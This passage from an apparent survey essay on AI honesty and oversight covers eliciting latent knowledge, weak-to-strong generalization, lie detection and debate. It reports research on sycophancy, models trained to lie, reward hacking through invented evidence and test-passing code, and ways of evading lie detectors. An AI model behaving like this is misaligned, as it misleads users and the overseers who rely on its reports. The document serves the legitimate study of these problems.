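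The model can avoid this by reporting both views. In the election example, it would report that it is 60% confident in 270 on its own, and about 86% confident in 250 after accounting for her reliability. She can check her answer against the independent view and use the revised view as the best overall estimate, without combining it with her own again.

The independent view has to come from a model that has not seen the user's opinion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that when one model saw another's first answer, it generally adopted it, even if it would have answered differently when asked separately, so they had both models answer before the debate began. A developer could similarly ask the question in a fresh conversation with the user's opinion removed. This takes a second run, and the developer must separate opinions from relevant facts. For example, it makes sense to remove a patient's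 theory about her symptoms but keep the list of medicines she takes, because the model would have less information without it.

Asking for a second opinion in the same message as a proposed answer may not prevent sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested a group of everyday phrasings, including "Could I get a second opinion? I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Across the group, Llama deferred to the user on 54.2% of questions and Qwen on 53.5%, close to their rates with plainer wording.

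### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses part of this problem. Under it, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however a user phrases a question, and should correct false statements politely, according to TechYes. This is nearly the same as aiming for a Pander Score of zero. A user's statement of expertise is harder to classify, because it may be evidence about the answer as well as part of the phrasing.

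OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a chain of command covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Someone entitled to give instructions can still be wrong about the facts. If a teacher asks for a worksheet based on 250 votes, the model can write it and point out that it believes the number is 270.

Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should think and behave, says that honesty can require disagreeing with experts when there is good reason to. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, and recognises that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Claude therefore has to judge how much weight to give a self-described expert's view, whereas OpenAI's rule puts more emphasis on keeping factual answers the same. Under either approach, the model in the election example could say that its information points to 270 and ask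 the teacher why she thinks otherwise.

An evaluator's reason would be more useful than her job title if the model could check it. But in Shapira and colleagues' tests, Llama gave in more often when users offered a reason than under any other kind of pressure, and Qwen gave in to reasons on more than 70% of questions. Some of those reasons only asserted that "the relevant principle" supported the wrong option.

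## Whether honesty taught on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

Most of the remedies so far, including balanced training against persuasion, need questions with known answers. Developers also want honest answers to questions that no evaluator can check, such as whether a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw. The simplest plan is to train the model on questions that people answer reliably and hope it answers the others as honestly. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the naive training strategy. He imagined an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell its owner that it expects one, even if no person could have worked that out.

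The plan assumes the model will learn to report what it knows. But a model could do equally well in training by predicting what a person would answer, because both approaches would give the same replies to questions people answer reliably.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of machinery. For each plan it considers, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, so the model contains information that people can't get from watching the video.

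A developer could add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct training answers while a weak AI runs the vault, because its tricks are obvious. They can't do this for a stronger AI, so the reporter's answers in that case depend on which rule it learned in training.

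A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Christiano had earlier called these the intended and instrumental policies.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
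| Nobody takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, but those cases don't distinguish between the rules. In the third case, a person would label the wrong answer as correct.

### What the training labels reward

Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 30 wrong in ways the model can predict, perhaps because they share a misconception. An honest model that gets every answer right matches 970 labels, while one that perfectly simulates the labellers matches all 1,000 because it reproduces their mistakes. Training adjusts a model to match its labels, so it favours the simulator.

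| Training labels | Honest model matches | Human simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 30 predictable errors | 970 | 1,000 |
| 1,000, with 30 random slips | 970 | 970 |
| 1,000, with no errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 with no errors, plus 50 correctly labelled thefts that would fool a viewer | 1,050 | 1,000 |

Random errors don't help the simulator, because it can't predict them. Predictable errors are more serious, and training can create more of them if a model learns to write wrong answers that evaluators accept. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that if the developer removes every error, the data still gives the model no reason to prefer telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

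The approach in the last row of the table would solve only part of the problem. An operator who knows where the diamond is could stage thefts that fool everyone else and label them correctly, which would penalise a reporter that predicts an ordinary viewer's beliefs. But the reporter could instead learn to predict what the operator would know, and it would still match every label. Its answers would differ from an honest reporter's only when the AI found a trick that the operator hadn't thought of, and nobody would be able to label those cases correctly.

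### Which rule is easier to learn?

If both rules fit the labels, the result depends on which is easier to learn in training. Optimists reply that honest reporting may be the simpler rule. The AI has already computed the diamond's location, so a direct translator only has to look it up and put it into words. A simulator also has to predict what a person would conclude from the video.

The two considerations can be compared by counting bits, or yes-or-no choices. Add the bits needed to describe each rule to the bits needed to correct its answers so that they match the labels. With 30 errors in 1,000 labels, the honest rule's corrections take about:

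1,000 × [0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.03)] ≈ 194 bits

The simulator needs no corrections. If training favoured the rule with the shorter total length, counting corrections, the honest rule would win only if its own description were at least 194 bits shorter than the simulator's. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 1,940 bits shorter, so collecting more equally flawed labels makes the honest rule less likely to win. Real training follows this calculation only loosely, but it shows how training could favour a simpler honest rule when the labels contain a few errors, but not when they contain many.

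Honest reporting may not be simpler, however. A language model has already learned a lot about predicting what people write, and a simulator can reuse that. An honest reporter has to translate the AI's picture of the world into human terms, which might be hard if that picture is very unlike a person's. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that records what is at each point in space. To say whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag, the reporter would have to search those points and convert them into places that people recognise. In one illustration, Christiano put the translation rules at 10,000 bits and the instructions for reusing predictions about people at 1,000. He made those numbers up, but with a gap like that, training would favour the simulator even if every label were correct.

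In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to ensure that training finds the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with honourable mentions bringing the total to $274,000. One winning idea imagined a thief who drops a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until the screen falls between two frames and nobody can see it. The simulator's answer then changes suddenly, while the translator's hardly changes, so a developer might penalise sudden changes.

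The center answered that an AI might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the facts it describes, so the translator's answers could also change sharply. The center wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so it counted any plausible example of failure against a proposal. Such examples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary model.

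### Why a weak model can't settle the question

The honest rule and the simulator give different answers only when the model knows something its evaluator doesn't. The weak model in the earlier example, which is right 60% of the time while its evaluator is right 90% of the time, corrects the evaluator on at most 6 questions in 100. Even on those questions, an honest model that knew the evaluator's answer would usually do best to give that answer, so both rules could produce the same 100 answers.

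If the stronger model is right 95% of the time, its evaluators are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model will be right where they are wrong on 28.5 of every 100 questions. Only those questions can reveal whether it reports what it knows. Good behaviour from a model that knows less than its evaluators is therefore little evidence of whether it has learned to report what it knows or to defer to them, because it rarely knows something they don't.

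Whether honesty carries over is hard to test when a model knows more than the people judging it, because somebody still has to mark its answers. Researchers have got around this by giving a strong model a deliberately weak evaluator, or by using questions they can check and training a model to answer them falsely.

### A small model as the evaluator

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human evaluator with a small model. They measured how far a stronger model could surpass this weak evaluator, rather than trying to improve the evaluator's judgment as methods such as debate do.

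The team, at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. It then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, it trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate how well that model could do. The main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

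In one test with photographs, the weak evaluator was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the large model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the evaluator and the large model, or about 42%, whereas a student that copied every one of the evaluator's mistakes would recover none.

The main tests used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer systems have long since surpassed. The largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

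| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak evaluators, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest evaluators, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies |

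Students did worst on the last task, which is the closest to how developers train assistants because it involves building a reward model. The correct label in that task was the reply people had preferred, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the student was truthful.

On the language questions, the widest gap was between an evaluator at about the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student. Ordinary training recovered about 25% of it, and the confidence method nearly 80%. This method trains the student towards a mixture of the evaluator's label and the student's own current answer:

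target = (1 − *α*) × evaluator's label + *α* × student's answer

For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75. If the evaluator labels a statement true (1) and the student leans towards false (0), the target is 0.25, so training pushes the student further towards false. This works when the student's initial answer is usually better than the evaluator's label. When the student and evaluator were close in ability, the method sometimes made results worse.

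### Did the students copy their evaluators?

With ordinary training, the students agreed with their evaluators more often than the evaluators were right, so they had learned some of the evaluators' mistakes. When the gap between student and evaluator was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student fitted the faulty labels more closely. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also found, through mathematical analysis, that the student's accuracy and calibration both depend on the weak model's, and that too much training leads the student to overfit the weak labels.

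Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which seems to support the optimists. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human evaluators. Their students had never learned to predict what a small model would say, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a human's mistakes may be much easier for them to copy.

The team tested this by changing the kind of error. In one experiment, the student could reproduce the evaluator's answers exactly, and it did little better than the evaluator. In another, the labels contained the same number of errors but at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels. This fits the loss argument, since only predictable errors favour a simulator.

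They then made copying as easy as possible by adding the evaluator's opinion to every question, either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect". With the opinion added, ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, down from about 20%. The confidence method recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%.

These prompts closely resemble the ones researchers use to test for sycophancy, but here the person stating the opinion also supplied the training label. People who rate replies to their own messages are in a similar position, because their messages often reveal what they believe. Unlike the evaluator in this experiment, however, they can still prefer a reply that corrects them.

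Unlike the main experiments, the naive training strategy uses only easy questions with correct labels. Burns and colleagues came closer to this by training models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before the training or slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well overall. These results are about skill as much as honesty, because a wrong chess move doesn't show that a model is hiding the right one.

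Another limitation is that people had already written about many of the topics in the language questions, so the models may have learned from examples of expert answers. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out. The photograph test is somewhat reassuring because the strong model had learned from pictures without seeing any labels, although sorting photographs is still a task that people do well.

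Burns and colleagues also found that a student could carry more accurate information than its answers showed. They used correct answers to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the student's internal activity. Training the student on the weak labels made this prediction easier, even though some labels were wrong. A probe's average accuracy was 72% before that training and 78% afterwards, which was noticeably better than the answers of students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way.

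### Truth for Alice and errors for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, asked whether a probe could find the truth when a model had learned to give false answers. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, models were trained to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, so they should accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject the correct sum, 68.

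The team made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight small open base models, now long superseded, and 12 sets of questions. For the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tried them on Bob's hardest. A useful probe therefore had to work both on harder questions and when the model's own answers were false.

They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one that had learned the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. For that method, this percentage ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging whether a city was in the northern hemisphere. On two sets of questions, the models had barely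 learned Bob's errors, so the percentage meant little.

The probe has a version of the reporter's problem. On Alice's questions, the truth and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes that read the model's middle layers usually followed the truth, while those that read later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer. The researchers could choose a layer without looking at Bob's answers by taking the earliest one that worked nearly as well as the best on Alice's questions. This rule worked well here, but the truth and the model's answer might not separate so neatly by layer in a different model.

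Some of the probes needed almost no labels, so researchers could fit them even to questions nobody can answer. The researchers used these probes to look for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. The probes recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions. When they were fitted to all the questions, including the hard ones, the figure fell to 36% for one method and 15% for the other.

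The team also built a detector that learned the probes' usual readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. Such a warning could be useful even if it doesn't reveal the right answer, because people would know which replies to distrust.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or a person's judgement, as long as it makes different mistakes. It would then serve as a second opinion, which a model that echoes its evaluator can't provide.

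The experiment made the task easier because training had rewarded these models for giving true answers to Alice, so they already used the truth when answering. If a model knows more than any evaluator, training may never have rewarded it for using that extra knowledge in an answer. The task was also easier because Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, whereas a human simulator would have to work out what a person believes.

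### Getting the model itself to tell the truth

In the next few years, researchers tried to extract hidden information from newer models, often by changing how the models answered. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the prompt or the training data, but they could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. However, a single word is a much simpler secret than a flaw in a complicated plan, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

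Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods across several situations in which models state things they believe to be false. They wanted a method that would make any model honest to the best of its knowledge. The best methods were fairly simple and included training the model on general examples of refusing to deceive and using prompts that encourage honesty. According to a summary of the work, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, the training raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five situations. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie also worked fairly well, scoring 0.82 to 0.88 on the measure Mallen and colleagues used.

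This is some evidence that honesty can carry over, because general examples helped in situations built around particular lies. But the models were still dishonest about a third of the time after the training. Measuring honesty also required the researchers to know what each model believed.

If a developer trains a model to say that the town library opened in 1971 when it opened in 1968, the model may come to believe 1971. A method for getting the model to say what it believes would then not produce 1968, and a lie detector would be right to find no lie. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Earlier results are therefore hard to interpret, whether a detector appeared to succeed or to fail. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they had verified, so that later tests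 could avoid this problem.

Casademunt and colleagues (2026) tested models that had become dishonest through a developer's ordinary training, rather than for an experiment. Qwen3, a family of open models from China, often gives false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests because its training included political censorship. It occasionally answers the same questions correctly, which suggests that it knows the facts. This case is closer to the real problem because its training taught the model to withhold something it knew. But the researchers could still check the answers against outside sources, and censoring chosen topics differs from learning to reproduce mistakes that evaluators don't know they are making.

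*Split Personality Training* (2026) comes closer to the reporter in the vault by training a second persona within the model that can draw on the model's internal state and report what the main persona leaves out. The loss argument applies here too. If people can label the second persona's training examples only where they know the truth, that persona could also learn to report what people would expect to hear.

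A developer might also penalise a model in training whenever a lie detector flags its reply as a lie. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can produce either honesty or better evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from replies collected in advance instead of from its own latest attempts, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. If the detector catches too few lies, training rewards bluffing, just as it does when an evaluator catches too few wrong answers. For questions that nobody can check, the developer has no direct way to measure what share of lies the detector catches.

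In some of the tests Anthropic published in 2026, specially trained detectors barely beat models that were simply prompted to judge, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors. Any such detector also scores only what a model asserts. The AI in the vault could truthfully report that the doors are locked and the alarm is on without mentioning that the diamond is gone.

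## An experiment in which evaluators became easier to mislead

In the vault example, a faked video hides the theft from everyone who watches it. Evaluators can also miss the truth when the evidence is available but they don't have time to examine it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder for such evaluators to catch. They found that it did, though a later review of their code raised serious doubts about what caused the effect.

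### Stories and programs

In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

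The team first trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for the stories and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs, to imitate good answers. It then applied reinforcement learning with an automatic reward in place of a human evaluator. For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

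For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

After the reinforcement learning, the real evaluators judged answers from before and after it without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers about stories were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the story and had three minutes to decide. Ten computer science and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. The team paid more for correct verdicts and had already dropped candidates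 who did badly in practice rounds, especially those who blindly agreed with the model.

### More approval without more accuracy

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The table covers 250 questions for each task.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
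| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong answers approved, per 100 questions | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Extra right answers approved, per 100 questions | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The third row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that accuracy stayed the same. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. Half the sum of the changes in the two rates is therefore the increase in wrong answers approved.

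Almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If the models had simply become more persuasive, evaluators should have approved more right answers too. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, although the comparison is slightly unfair to them because "unsure" counted as a rejection.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not caused by a few careless people. Evaluators also spent at least as much time as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for actually being correct, its accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards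 were the cause.

A model also has more reason to guess when evaluators catch fewer of its errors. With the general reward, evaluators caught about 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% afterwards. The 3-point penalty should make a model abstain when it is less than 75% sure. If evaluators never rejected a right answer, that threshold would fall to about 53% when they caught 53% of errors, and to about 16% when they caught 30%. So a model that becomes more convincing can gain reward by answering questions it knows even less about.

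### What convinced the evaluators

The story model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might begin an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout each argument, its invented statistics and selected quotations looked relevant, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

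The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first. Because evaluators couldn't follow the code, they relied on their own three to five tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

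Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would write, which would be a limited form of the human simulator. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the model for passing easy tests, and people also write easy tests.

The team also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the team's probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, this shows only that a probe built for one kind of deception failed to transfer to another. The model may still have had some internal sign of its errors.

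### What a time limit does to an able evaluator

Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 15 minutes to read one of these stories. In three minutes, she can read a fifth of it or skim for the relevant passage. The time limit makes her a much less reliable judge, even though her reading ability hasn't changed.

Suppose she would be right 95% of the time after reading the whole story, and a modest model that reads it in seconds is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, she would be right in 89% of their disagreements. If the time limit reduces her accuracy to 60%, she would be right in only 39% of them. The capability gap has reversed although neither has learned or forgotten anything, and deferring to her would now make the model less accurate.

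The 60% is realistic, because evaluators judged 57% to 59% of the story answers correctly before reinforcement learning, when guessing would have given 50%. Three minutes is generous by some standards. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on a judgement. But the team never varied the time limit, so we can't tell how much of the effect more time would have removed.

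### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. They described the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted on LessWrong in December 2025 and later presented at the conference where the original paper had appeared. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

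Their first objection is that neither reward model was given the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Neither could verify that a quotation was real or an answer correct, so they could reward little besides how plausible the argument sounded.

The model in training didn't see most of the story either. The code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. So the model could do little except guess and defend its guess. When the critics repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original run with the general reward, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between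 two options.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not expect this to explain most of the programming result, and they did not rerun that experiment.

They did rerun the story task with the general reward.

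| Run | What the model and reward model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Shortened story for the model, none for the reward model | Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly |
| Newer model and new prompts | The same | Accuracy stayed close to guessing, with no fall as reward rose |
| Newer model and new prompts | The full story for both | Accuracy rose to just over 70% |

The last run shows that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the information and its reward model can check the answer. In the middle run, the information was still missing but accuracy no longer fell, so the newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) or the new prompts must also have made a difference. This conflicts with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing information entirely explains the original effect in this setting. The new prompts asked the model to reason before answering. They also described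 a system for marking which quotations came from the story, which may have discouraged the model from inventing quotations.

The critics also measured something different from what Wen and colleagues claimed. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, but the original paper's main finding was that people's approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. No one asked people to judge the answers from the new runs.

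### The original team's reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the work as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the models to deceive people or directly rewarded deception, and they still called the deception unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that shortening text is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to avoid it.

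The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, and the evaluators in this experiment had the story open while they judged. A reward model that never receives the story can't check answers against it. The critics also point out that judges in the earlier research the team cited had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which says it studied a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts itself with work that sets models up to misbehave.

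Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentioned these features. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model did receive the opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

### What is left of the result

The critique explains how the story models might have become so convincing. It doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more of the models' wrong answers, because the critics did not repeat that test. The experiment still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes, which is that a model trained against a reward that can't check facts can become better at convincing people who could check them but have little time. The size of the effect in a well-built system is unknown, and Chandna and colleagues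 think the reported figures are probably much too high.

Because of the missing text, the model usually couldn't work out the answer during training. It was therefore claiming more confidence than its information supported, much like the models that learned to bluff when nobody checked, rather than hiding an answer it knew. It misled the evaluators even though they had more of the story than it did, so a model doesn't have to know more than its evaluators to mislead them if they can't check its claims in time.

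The programming result is more convincing because the model usually saw the whole problem. But it depended on a reward that the team designed to imitate evaluators' habit of running a couple of easy tests. A reward model trained on programmers' real verdicts might give a different result.

No replication with human evaluators had turned up by November 2026, when *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still described the experiment as the closest earlier result to its own. In a related result, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, over 80% of a model's replies received the top rating, a 48% increase, but in one test the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and more often created a false impression with true statements. That test counted misleading language, though, not wrong answers that people accepted. Fluri, one of the critics, has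 since co-written a broader argument on the same theme. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) contend that many studies describing misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

### AI against expert persuaders

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were small, and newer ones are far more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed compared with those of people who had a neutral chat.

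| Human persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points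 to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of this shows that the models had learned to mislead anyone. The researchers had told them to persuade by providing information, and policy proposals have no answer key, so there was no way to count how often people accepted a wrong answer. A model could score just as well by using accurate facts to persuade people to support a sound policy.

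The study does show that the people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. The share of claims in a conversation that an automated fact-checker found inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. If evaluators reward answers in the same way, their ratings won't train a model to favor true claims over false ones. However, these participants weren't trying to catch errors, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find them.

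The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies averaging 294 words, while the debaters' replies averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 claims per conversation and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Developers could limit the number of claims in an answer or give evaluators more time for each one, but neither experiment tested whether either change would help people catch false claims.

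## Debate between two models before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed rewarding a second model for exposing the first one's mistakes to a human judge. A person who hears dozens of claims in one conversation can't check them all, but she might be able to check one if someone who knows the subject tells her it is false. Debate became one of the main proposals in scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge work they can't reliably judge on their own.

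### How a debate works

The debaters are usually two copies of the same model, so that they are evenly matched. A debate has five steps:

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each model gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each more likely to win.

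A developer might instruct the judge to choose whichever model "said the most useful true thing". Since human time is expensive, a reward model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask for an answer. Debate is therefore mainly a way to produce a better training signal than ratings of single answers.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of passports herself, but she can understand each point once a debater raises it. The debate ends when neither side can change her mind again.

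The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by giving an answer that will survive its opponent's challenge. A human simulator, which repeats what the judge already believes, can lose to an opponent that shows her she is wrong. But the reward still depends on her verdict, so a model can win by predicting what she will believe after hearing the other side.

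Some questions are too hard for either model. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits this and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. If the judge accepted that argument too easily, the models would learn to make it about every question.

### Settling a long question with a short debate

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing time or memory they need. They replaced the judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃*x* means "Alice can find a statement *x*", and ∀*y* means "whatever Bob replies".

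| What the judge does | Formula | Problems this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | *H*(*q*) | P: problems she can solve quickly |
| Checks one model's answer | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP: problems whose solutions she can check quickly, as with a finished sudoku |
| Hears one argument and one reply | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | A larger class, called Σ₂P |
| Hears a debate that can lengthen with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H* | PSPACE: problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long they take |

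A judge who could check only answers to NP questions from one model could thus settle any PSPACE question if two models debated perfectly. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

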